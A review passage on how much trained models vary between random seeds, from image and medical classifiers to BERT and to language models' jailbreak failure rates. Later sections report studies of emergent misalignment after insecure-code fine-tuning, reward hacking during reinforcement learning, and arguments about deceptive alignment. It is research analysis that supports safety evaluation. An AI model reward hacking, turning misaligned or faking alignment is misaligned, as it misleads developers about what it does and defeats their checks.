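But most of the drop in accuracy was common to all runs. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 model's accuracy by 56 points, and a better choice of seed would have avoided at most a small part of that. A single checkpoint would have been enough to show that ResNet-50 does badly on pixelated images. The other 49 were needed only to measure how much the result depended on the run, and on images with changed brightness they added little.

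Extra pretraining made BiT far more accurate under every shift, but it did not consistently make its runs more alike. Their accuracy varied less than that of ResNet-50 runs on pixelated images, but more on images with changed contrast. BiT runs with higher held-out scores tended to do better on ObjectNet, with a rank correlation of 0.47. D'Amour and colleagues also compared the spread between models with the spread expected if errors fell on the models at random. For both networks, the spread was clearly larger than this on ObjectNet. On the standard images it was about as expected, which agrees with Jordan's finding that runs barely differ in quality on the training distribution.

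The medical results are less clear-cut, partly because the test sets were much smaller. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting weights of their last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the 3,712 images of the standard test. The difference remained after allowing for the noisier scores that a smaller test gives (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). Calibration curves, which compare predicted with actual risk, also differed markedly between two of the models for the new camera type, though they were nearly identical for each of the four camera types in the training data.

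Ten models for classifying skin conditions seemed to differ in how well they worked for patients with different skin types. To check this, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels and calculated how often results for the random groups varied as much as results for the real ones.

| Skin type | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
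| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Sampling noise is therefore enough to explain the spread for types II, III and V. Even the result for type IV is weak evidence, because four independent tests have an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or less when there is no real difference. D'Amour and colleagues rightly call these results exploratory. A developer who tests ten runs on a small subgroup and keeps the one that looks fairest might be choosing it because of noise alone.

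The clearest medical example uses linear models to predict traits from genetic variants. Variants that lie close together tend to occur together, so researchers usually sort them into clusters and use one variant from each. Any member of a cluster works about equally well in the population that supplied the data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure with different choices of variants. The predictors performed similarly on British test data, but their performance varied much more on people of other backgrounds, and the rank correlation between their scores on the two groups was only 0.135. The usual rule for choosing variants did slightly better than random choices on the British data and no better on the other group. This experiment varied the procedure rather than the seed, but the choice of variant was just as arbitrary.

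Another model predicted acute kidney injury from the hospital records of about 700,000 patients. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of it, using five seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit, the component that carries information from one time step to the next. They then shifted the recorded times of day and deleted blood tests not needed for the diagnosis. Accuracy fell and varied more among the 15 models. Two models that differed only in their seeds each changed many of their decisions, mostly for different patients.

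Hospitals order tests at certain times for practical reasons, so a model that relies on timing may fail when a hospital changes its routine. In a preliminary experiment, removing the time stamps from the training data left the held-out score unchanged. This result would be expected if the problem were underspecification, because the data would also allow an equally good model that doesn't rely on timing. If the problem were structural, the score should have dropped.

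Changing the seed explores only a small part of what a procedure could return. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, deliberately search for models that differ. They define the degree of underspecification as the share of a model class taken up by the largest set of models that have low training and validation error but disagree almost completely on shifted inputs. Nobody can calculate this share for a realistic network, so they train several models together and penalise them for reacting to the same features of an input. If the models still reach the same accuracy, the data allow several ways of solving the task. In one experiment, three models gave the same answers to most questions about photographs while relying on different parts of the pictures. This method can find models that 50 seeds would miss, but it does not show how likely an ordinary training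 run is to produce them.

### One hundred BERT models

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, ran a larger experiment on a language task. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and used the same data, differing only in the starting weights of a small output layer and the order of the examples.

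On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, which checks whether models rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if both use the same words. This shortcut usually works on the standard data, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". When the subject and object were swapped like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%.

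Swaps were among the worst cases. Performance was reasonably consistent across runs in five of HANS's six main categories. In the sixth, where the conclusion uses only words from the premise but doesn't follow from it, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. Even there, nearly all the models did badly by human standards. The models differed mainly in whether they always used the shortcut or sometimes avoided it.

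The errors of Jordan's fully trained image classifiers were nearly independent. On the swaps, errors are correlated, because a model that uses the shortcut gets nearly all the swaps wrong. If errors were independent, accuracy on even as few as 100 swaps would have a standard deviation of at most 5 points between runs, far too little to explain the observed range.

The difference did not show up in standard test scores because the test contains few sentences of this kind. If swaps made up one example in 1,000, a model that got them all wrong would score only 0.07 percentage points lower than one that got two thirds of them right. That gap is smaller than the sampling error, which is about 0.37 points for a test with 9,815 examples, the size McCoy and colleagues used.

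D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT and also varied the pretraining seed. They pretrained five models and fine-tuned each 20 times. Standard accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, but results on HANS again varied widely and had almost no correlation with standard accuracy (0.07). Results on most other stress tests were also hard to predict, although the correlation was about 0.4 for sentences with spelling errors. Models that did well on one stress test were often no better than average on another.

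The pretraining seed mattered too, since fine-tuned models from the same pretrained checkpoint tended to resemble each other. In a related task, the models scored how similar two sentences were. Their scores for sentences about men, women and professions correlated with the actual share of women in each profession, at 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the seeds. The more accurate models were not noticeably more stereotyped. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that a stress-test result describes an individual checkpoint, and that claims about an architecture or learning algorithm need to be tested on several seeds.

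Do such models differ by degrees, or are there distinct kinds? Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined this with the 100 models from McCoy and colleagues. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of two models, every mixture

θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

is also a model, and one can measure its loss on the standard test. Between two models that rely on the word-overlap shortcut, the loss stays low all the way, and the same is true between two models that avoid it more often. Between a model of one kind and a model of the other, the loss rises to a barrier in the middle. The two kinds therefore lie in separate regions of weight space. Juneja and colleagues found similar clusters in two other language tasks. In one of these, detecting paraphrases, they also followed the models through training. Models near the boundary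 sometimes moved to the other cluster, but those near the centre of a cluster became more firmly settled in it, so longer training would not have rescued them.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, located the difference inside the network by joining the early layers of one model to the late layers of another. Joining them at an early layer worked for any pair of models, but joining them in roughly the last quarter of the network sharply reduced accuracy if one model was among the ten best on the word-overlap test and the other was among the ten worst.

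Both methods use only ordinary data from the training distribution, so they can reveal that two runs with similar scores have learned different things before anyone has designed the right stress test. But they can't show which run is better, or whether both are bad. Juneja and colleagues also found that the two clusters differed somewhat in their standard scores.

### When held-out accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

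Many shifts are much more benign. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, with different settings, training lengths and seeds. They plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on the original test, after applying Φ⁻¹ to both. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

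| Original data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | a new collection in the same style | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 images | the same images with fog added | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | a new collection in the same style | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |

R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains. Models usually did worse on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount. Changing model size, training length or the amount of data moved a model along the line rather than away from it. For such a shift, the held-out score is a good guide to which model will do best on the shifted data.

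Miller and colleagues prove that a line can arise in a simple case. There are two classes, and the inputs in each follow a normal distribution in d dimensions with standard deviation σ. The shift multiplies the distance between the classes by a factor a and the standard deviation by a factor γ, and moves the class centres by an amount b in a random direction. (Miller and colleagues write α and β for a and b.) For a linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction, with probability at least 1 − δ,

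|Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) − (a/γ) Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)| ≤ (b/(γσ)) √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

Here δ is a probability over the direction of the shift, not over the training run or the test sample. If d = 10,000, a = 0.7, γ = 1, b = σ and δ = 0.05, a classifier with an original accuracy of 95% has a shifted accuracy within about 0.6 percentage points of 87.5% for all but 5% of directions.

The theorem fits the result on random features. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is very unlikely to be one to which a particular model is especially sensitive, so all models of equal accuracy lose about the same amount of accuracy. If someone chooses the direction after looking at the model, the guarantee no longer applies, and Miller and colleagues note that the relation between the two accuracies can then fail to hold.

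Equally accurate models can also differ under shift even when R² is high. An R² of 0.99 leaves 1% of the variance unexplained, so the typical distance from the line is one tenth of the standard deviation across the collection. If a collection mixes very weak and very strong models, and their accuracies under shift have a standard deviation of 10 points, individual models can lie about one point off the line. This distance is small on a chart of a thousand models, but it is several times the 0.11 points that separated the ResNet-50 runs on the standard test.

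For some shifts, accuracy on familiar inputs hardly predicts accuracy on shifted ones. In Camelyon17, models look for breast cancer in tissue images, and the shifted data come from a hospital that supplied no training images. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% at the new one. Much of this variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged each type of model over ten runs, so the choice of architecture and settings mattered as well as the seed. Neither effect was visible in held-out accuracy. Strong data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images, reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

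How a shift changes the data can matter more than how severe it looks. When Miller and colleagues added the same amount of independent noise to every pixel of the CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the images.

Models with better held-out scores sometimes even do worse on shifted data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this in several real datasets. In such cases, a developer who picks models by held-out score will systematically miss the ones that do best on the shifted data, and so will a researcher who studies shifts using models picked this way. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with many irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. A model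 can fit wrongly labelled examples by giving weight to irrelevant features, which may do little harm until a shift changes those features. Even a mild negative correlation would be a problem for a certifier, because a higher held-out score would then be evidence that a checkpoint does worse on shifted data.

Measuring the line requires labelled examples from the shifted distribution. With enough of them, one can test the checkpoint on them directly, which gives a valid bound whether or not there is a line.

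### Disagreement between runs as an estimate of error

Unlabelled inputs are much easier to collect. A developer can train a second model, run both on the new inputs and count how often they disagree. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that this disagreement rate was close to the test error for several kinds of image classifier. If the two runs used the same data and differed only in their seeds, the error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

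Two models could agree on every wrong answer, so their disagreement rate need not match their error rate. Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal on average if the collection of all possible runs is *calibrated*. Roughly, this means that answers chosen by a share q of the runs are right a share q of the time. Suppose 80% of runs label an image "cat" and 20% label it "dog". Two random runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If such images really are cats 80% of the time and dogs 20% of the time, a random run is wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%.

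The equality holds on average over runs, so disagreement estimates R(A) on the new inputs, not R(f) for a particular model. If one of two models is excellent and the other is terrible, they will disagree often, but the disagreement will not show which one is excellent.

The estimate also depends on calibration, and Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that checking calibration on the new inputs requires the labels that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. They also found that calibration gets worse as the models disagree more, so good calibration on familiar data may not carry over. The estimate is therefore least reliable when disagreement is high, which is when the developer most needs to know the error rate. Jiang and colleagues had already reported mixed results under shift. They tested pretrained networks that had been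 trained on one style of image (photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches) on another of these styles. The equality held approximately in most combinations but failed in three, including the move from photographs to sketches.

The experiments of D'Amour and McCoy provide a further check, because both groups reported accuracy and disagreement for the same models.

| Models and test | Average error | Disagreement between two runs |
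|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 24.1% | 16.0% |
| ResNet-50, ObjectNet | 74.1% | 50.9% |
| BiT, ImageNet | 13.8% | 6.4% |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 48.0% | 25.3% |
| BERT, standard sentence pairs | about 16% | 6.9% |

Disagreement rose with error for both image networks, so it indicated a problem on ObjectNet. But it was far too low as an estimate of the true error, which was about 1.5 to 2.3 times as high. The gap is largest for BiT and BERT, whose runs all started from the same pretrained checkpoint and may have inherited the same mistakes. All 100 BERT models gave the wrong answer to 526 of the 9,815 standard examples, and these account for about a third of the average error. Some of those examples are probably mislabeled, but comparing runs cannot detect an error that every run makes. Disagreement can therefore reveal underspecification but not a purely structural failure.

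Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to use agreement without assuming calibration. They measured how often pairs of neural networks agree on the original data and on the shifted data, and plotted one against the other on the Φ⁻¹ scale. If accuracy follows a line, agreement follows nearly the same line, and the second line requires no labels. For a new version of the CIFAR-10 test set, agreement gave

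Φ⁻¹(shifted) = 0.857 × Φ⁻¹(original) − 0.205

For a model with 95% accuracy on the original test, this predicts 88.6% on the new one, while the line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.9%. Where accuracy on the new test was linearly related to accuracy on the original, the predictions of Baek and colleagues were off by 2 percentage points or less on average.

The method can also show, without any labels, when held-out accuracy is a poor guide to performance on new inputs, which is perhaps its most useful feature for a certifier. On the Camelyon17 tissue images, the R² of the agreement line was only 0.23, a sign that held-out accuracy would not reliably predict accuracy at the new hospital. The method's predictions have limited value for choosing between seeds, because they are the same for every model with the same held-out score. Nobody has proved that the two lines must coincide, either.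 Baek and colleagues found that they do for neural networks but not for several older types of model, and could not fully explain why.

*ODP-Bench* (2025), a more recent comparison of methods for predicting performance under shift, suggests that calibration matters less for ranking models than for estimating their error. In its tests, agreement ranked models almost perfectly on microscope images of cells, with a rank correlation of 0.98, even though calibration was much worse there than on artistic versions of ImageNet objects, where the correlation was 0.93. A certificate gives a failure rate, however, and a ranking can be perfect even if every model fails twice as often as predicted.

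### Newer models and harder shifts

Most of these experiments used models that are small and old by current standards. Repeating them for a current vision or multimodal model would mean training it dozens of times, and few studies have directly measured how much such runs differ. The recent evidence is mostly about the tests and smaller components.

Some of the classic shifts are no longer difficult. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) examines CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from a huge collection of web pages. CLIP does well on the standard benchmarks for shift without any training on their tasks, possibly because its pretraining data contained similar images or the test images themselves. The paper therefore fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet and tests it on a wider range of datasets, with unfamiliar images and labels. Sketches or foggy streets may be shifted inputs for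 a network trained only on clear photographs, but not for one trained on much of the web. A good score on an old stress test is thus weak evidence that a current model is well specified.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) studies probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to judge whether its answer is reliable. In the main experiment, the probes' score fell from 0.63 on familiar data to 0.57 on a new dataset and 0.35 on a different task. Across five seeds, scores varied more under larger shifts, but every seed showed the same overall pattern of decline. As with ResNet-50 on pixelated images, retraining with a new seed changes how badly a probe fails but does not prevent the failure.

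For claims in medical imaging that one model beats another, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variance between seeds to the usual sampling variance and shows by simulation that a convincing claim then needs stronger evidence. Suppose a new model scores 2 points higher, with a standard error of 0.8 points from the test sample. The difference is 2.5 standard errors, which looks significant. If retraining would change each model's score with a standard deviation of 1 point, the total standard error is √(0.8² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.6 points, and the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors. The correction suits a claim about methods, but a hospital choosing between two finished checkpoints for use on the tested distribution does not need it.

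One remedy researchers are exploring is test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model to the inputs it receives in use (*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, 2026). A certificate for such a system would have to cover the adjustment as well as the original weights.

A developer who can't retrain a model can still choose how many stress tests to run on the one checkpoint they have. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) followed language models through fine-tuning and compared their scores on several shifted test sets, after removing the part that ordinary test performance explained. The remaining scores rose and fell together for some pairs of test sets, but for others one rose as the other fell. The same pair could also behave in opposite ways for different models. The paper recommends using several shifted test sets, because a model that improves on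 one may be getting worse on another.

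## Language models trained again from the same recipe

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Chance affects both stages, so the result of testing one model's refusals depends on both what the recipe usually produces and what happened in that run. Separating these effects requires several pretraining runs from the same recipe, which is expensive.

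Chang and colleagues avoided most of the expense by starting from DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 data recipes with three seeds each. A data recipe is a choice of source texts and how to filter, deduplicate and mix them. All 75 models have a billion parameters. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same training but two seeds that changed only the order of the examples, for a total of 150 models. They then gave every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests worded to get past a model's safeguards) and sampled 20 answers to each prompt. Another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

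Each model therefore has a failure rate for every prompt, like a row in the table of runs and inputs. To measure how closely two rows agree, the researchers correlated them. Twenty answers give only a rough failure rate, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly, and the researchers corrected for this:

corrected correlation = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here r is the observed correlation, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two rows, which come from comparing each model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones.

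| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Second model's failure rate on the first model's worst tenth of prompts, relative to the first | Chance that a prompt with a failure rate of at least 90% on the first also has one on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

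Squaring the correlation between two rows gives the share of the variation in one that the other predicts. A model from a different recipe predicts about 61% of it, because nearly all models refuse the plainest requests and fail on the strongest jailbreaks. Sharing the recipe raises this to 66%, and sharing the pretraining run raises it to 97%. The three kinds of pair ranked in this order for all 25 recipes.

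The third column shows that a prompt that often works on one model will usually work on another run's model too, only about 7% less often, so a jailbreak found on one checkpoint is still good evidence that models from other runs may be vulnerable too. The ranking of attacks is much less stable. The most successful type of attack on one model was also the most successful on the other in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe.

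A correlation between two models' failures doesn't measure how often either model fails. If one model failed exactly half as often as another on every prompt, the two would correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues found that the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in overall failure rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain because there were only 25 recipes, and the 95% interval for the recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. A single model's failure rate had a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points around its recipe's average, about as large as the spread of the averages. Testing one model from each of two recipes would have ranked the recipes differently from their six-model averages 23% of the time.

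### The same seed again

Reusing a model's seed does not necessarily reproduce the model. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. After safety training, models from these three runs correlated with each other at 0.844. For this recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between models from runs with different seeds and 0.985 between models from a single run, so reusing the seed closed less than a fifth of the gap. The original run used different hardware and software, but this explains little, because the two reruns used the same hardware and software and still correlated at only 0.851.

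The likely cause is rounding. Graphics processors add up long lists of numbers in an order that varies between executions, and rounding makes the sum depend slightly on the order. In short test runs with the same seed, the weights already differed by a few parts in a million after the first step. After 100 steps, the difference was about 2%. After a full rerun, the weights were 94% as far from the original weights as those from a run with a different seed.

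Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no measurable difference. Pairs of models that shared one of these correlated at 0.822, against 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. A seed is therefore a poor substitute for the trained weights as a record of which model someone tested.

The judge in these experiments made many mistakes. By its labels, the models failed on 52.8% of the prompts on average, but an audit lowered the estimate to 27.8%. Such errors could make two models from the same run look more alike than they are, since their answers are often nearly identical and would mislead the judge in the same way. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models without seeing the judge's verdicts. By their labels, the uncorrected correlation was still 0.156 higher between models from the same run than between models from different runs, compared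 with 0.203 by the judge's labels. The 95% interval for the human figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294, which confirms the direction of the effect but leaves its size uncertain.

The models' small size is a more serious limitation. The gap between same-run and different-run pairs was 0.204 for models with 150 million parameters, 0.211 for 300 million and 0.171 for a billion. These results don't justify extrapolating to models hundreds of times larger. The post-training also left out reinforcement learning, an important stage for current models. And because these models failed on more than a quarter of the prompts, they aren't evidence of how much runs differ in failures that happen once in 100,000 inputs.

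### Other families of pretraining runs

Experiments with larger models test abilities rather than refusals. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning with about 10,000 questions, the models averaged 70.1%, with a standard deviation between runs of about 0.2 points. This deviation is less than half the sampling error of a single score, which fits Jordan's finding that runs hardly differ in quality on familiar inputs.

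Madaan and colleagues describe the variation between seeds as generally well below the 95% confidence interval of a single model, but this compares one standard deviation with about two standard errors. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, for example, the standard deviation between the ten runs was 0.87 points and the interval was plus or minus 1.07, so the standard error was only about 0.55. Because the standard deviation was larger than the standard error, some of the runs were probably really better than others.

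Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained smaller models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Accuracy was consistent across seeds, but agreement between two seeds on individual questions was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two outliers were both among the ten runs at the largest size, and they were the only runs with sudden spikes in training loss. A developer who trains only once might therefore get some warning of an outlier from the training log.

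*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how much next-word predictions differ between seeds during training. The predictions first converge, then diverge sharply, and then, except in the smaller models, slowly converge again. Larger models reconverge faster, which is some reason to expect two frontier runs to resemble each other more than two billion-parameter runs do. But convergence was weaker for infrequent words and for words that carry content, so two runs might agree well on ordinary text and still differ on a rare and dangerous subject.

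### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Varying the seed takes less compute in later stages of training. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless question-and-answer data, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled, according to an automated judge. Fine-tuning made every model substantially more harmful. In the most extreme case, one model with a billion parameters scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, after the same amount of training on the same data.

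Some of that gap may be due to chance. If errors on the 440 requests were independent, the scores would have a standard deviation of up to 2 points, and the best and worst of five runs would typically be 4 or 5 points apart. A gap of 9 points would then have a probability of about 1% in any one comparison, but this gap was the largest of 40 overlapping comparisons (four combinations, five training lengths and two sampling temperatures). The figures show that one recipe can lead to quite different published scores without any misreporting. They are weaker evidence that the two models would differ by as much on new requests.

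The same caution applies to *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads a model to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure and on secure code, with two seeds each, and compared the answers. Two models were significantly more misaligned after insecure code on both seeds, three on only one seed, and seven on neither. The three models with split results still got worse on both seeds. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, lost 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed and 2.06 with the other. The split results don't show that chance decides whether these models become misaligned, because a significant result on one seed and an insignificant one on the other do not show that the two differ.

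The timing of the problem varied more visibly. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without a significant loss of alignment came at step 24 on one seed and step 12 on the other, out of about 40. A developer who chose to stop at step 20 based on the first run could have ended up with a misaligned model from the second. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend early stopping, but given their results, the stopping point should probably be chosen separately for each run.

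*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports an attempt to reach a better-aligned solution to one narrow fine-tuning task by changing the learning schedule. No strong run had better overall alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that the data, rather than the path of training, determines the outcome, though a failed search on one task cannot rule out that a better-aligned solution exists.

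Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass some automatic check, can produce larger differences. The model may learn *reward hacking*, which means passing the check without doing the task. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and noted the onset of hacking, defined as the first step at which at least half of the answers were hacks. The onset varied substantially between runs of the same recipe. Predictions of the median onset in five runs, based on another five, were off by 23.5% on average.

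Variation between training runs can also make comparisons between recipes unreliable. *Why2Speak* (2026) tested two reward schemes with three seeds each and measured how strongly a model's behaviour depended on its stated reasoning. The scheme that rewarded accuracy gave 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the one that rewarded faithful reasoning gave 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The second scheme has the higher average, but the first scheme's scores span a range about three times as large as the difference between the averages, and a comparison of one run from each could have favoured either scheme.

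### When runs fall into clusters

Suppose that in ten reinforcement-learning runs, the model learns to cheat in seven, breaks down in two and stays honest in one. An average over the runs would describe a somewhat dishonest, somewhat broken model that none of them produced.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found clusters of this kind in real training runs. They trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not. The split remained when they scored the models by loss instead of exact answers, so exact-answer scoring did not create it.

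If a share p of runs succeed, with average score μ₁, and the rest score μ₀ on average, the overall mean is

pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀

A rise in this mean from 30% to 60% could come from successful runs scoring higher or from twice as many runs succeeding. Zhao and colleagues argue that the second possibility explains why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. The share of successful runs rises gradually with size, but anyone who trains only one model at each size sees a jump when a run happens to succeed.

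They found the same pattern in a real language model, Qwen2.5, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, trained the model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, and repeated this 80 times for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, runs of the 500-million-parameter version formed two clusters. Runs in one cluster scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while runs in the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. With over 20% MMLU questions, or with a model three times as large, every run scored around or above the level of guessing. So the clusters appear, at least for this ability, when the data or the model is only just sufficient.

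Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in a follow-up study, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They gave simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence, to Pythia models trained with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Some of the small models never learned to continue the sequence. At 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten did, though at different times. In each case the ability appeared abruptly, together with certain attention patterns, which determine which earlier words a model uses to predict the next one. To test whether the patterns were the cause, the researchers copied them from the first checkpoint that could do the task into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the ability.

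Baherwani and colleagues give one reason why two training runs from the same recipe can produce qualitatively different models. Both runs have to learn the same useful pattern, but by chance one may not learn it before training ends.

When runs fall into clusters, R(A) is a poor guide to a single checkpoint, but the checkpoint is easy to test if someone knows what to test. Suppose that successful runs get 90% of some task right and the others get nothing right. A model from the upper cluster would get five independent questions all wrong only once in 100,000 times, so five questions are enough to identify the cluster. The danger remains when the clusters differ in an ability or a failure that nobody thought to check.

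Small studies can easily miss a cluster or mistake it for ordinary noise. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the study of repeated fine-tuning mentioned earlier, the three seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and none was close to the mean of 73.8. In the low run, 41% of answers lacked the final line that the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. The paper reasonably interprets this as an occasional failure rather than noise spread evenly across runs, but its estimate that one run in three goes wrong is based on a single bad run. All three models reasoned in Greek, as they were fine-tuned to do, so the directly trained behaviour was stable even though the scores varied.

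### Does training lead to one disposition or several?

Researchers who worry about advanced AI ask a more general version of this question. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 post by Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger, defines *path dependence* as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training run. Nearly every run produces a model that behaves the same way if path dependence is low, but when it is high, small changes in training can produce models that behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs.

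Hubinger's main concern in the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* is a model that behaves well in training only as a means to some other goal. On the training data, it is indistinguishable from a model that has the intended goal, so which of the two a developer gets depends on which one training tends to find. If path dependence is high, that depends on how many steps lead to each kind of model and how much each step improves performance. If path dependence is low, only the end points matter, and training finds whichever solution is simplest in the relevant sense. Hubinger argues that deceptive alignment is the default outcome of machine learning, a much stronger claim than the seed experiments can support.

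As evidence for high path dependence, the talk cites the BERT models that handled swapped sentences very differently. It also cites the well-known unreliability of reinforcement learning, where the same setup can succeed on one run and learn nothing on the next. The newer results on reward hacking and on clusters are also consistent with high path dependence.

As evidence for low path dependence, Hubinger cites *grokking*, in which a network fits its training examples long before it generalises, and then settles on an exact algorithm. Other experiments compared gradient descent with drawing random weights until some fit the data. The two methods found particular solutions with similar probabilities, which suggests that the route through training hardly mattered. The reconvergence of larger models and the failed search for a better-aligned fine-tune also support low path dependence. At the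 time, Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but said that both high and low path dependence remained serious possibilities.

Grokking may be weaker evidence against path dependence than it looks, because eventual convergence helps only if training lasts long enough. In the Pythia experiments, some runs stopped before they had learned what other runs had. A commenter on the 2022 post pointed out that two clearly different runs are enough to show path dependence, but ruling it out would require showing that models agree on essentially all inputs. The commenter also suggested asking about a particular training process instead of machine learning in general, since developers might be able to choose a process with more or less path dependence.

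The results of Chang and colleagues suggest going further and assessing path dependence separately for each behaviour, since a single label for the whole training process would hide differences between behaviours. Rounding errors alone were enough to change which prompts a model failed on, so path dependence was extreme in that respect. The overall failure rate depended much more on the recipe.

A certifier can find a bad disposition that follows from the recipe by studying any one run, but if the disposition depends on the run, the certifier has to look for it in the checkpoint itself. This is much like the earlier contrast between structural failures and underspecification. Hebbar and Hubinger add that high path dependence makes checks during training more useful, because features that form early tend to persist. With low path dependence, the model could reorganise late in training and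 make an early check worthless.

None of the experiments found deceptive alignment, and repeating them with larger models might not reveal it, because they compare runs by their behaviour on tests that a deceptively aligned model would pass.

### When a developer can train only once

Nobody pretrains a frontier model ten times to measure the variation between seeds. Rerunning even a billion-parameter model once took Chang and colleagues about 745 GPU-hours. A developer who wants to know that variation has to estimate it another way.

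One option is to repeat the whole recipe with a smaller model, which worked well for predicting when reward hacking starts. Deng and colleagues fitted a simple simulator to ten runs of a 600-million-parameter model and used it to predict the median onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The average error was 11.3%, less than half the error from taking the median of five real runs of the target recipe, because that median is very noisy. But the simulator required the same pool of programming problems and some initial answers from the larger model, and it predicts the distribution of onsets, not when reward hacking will start in the run that the developer deploys.

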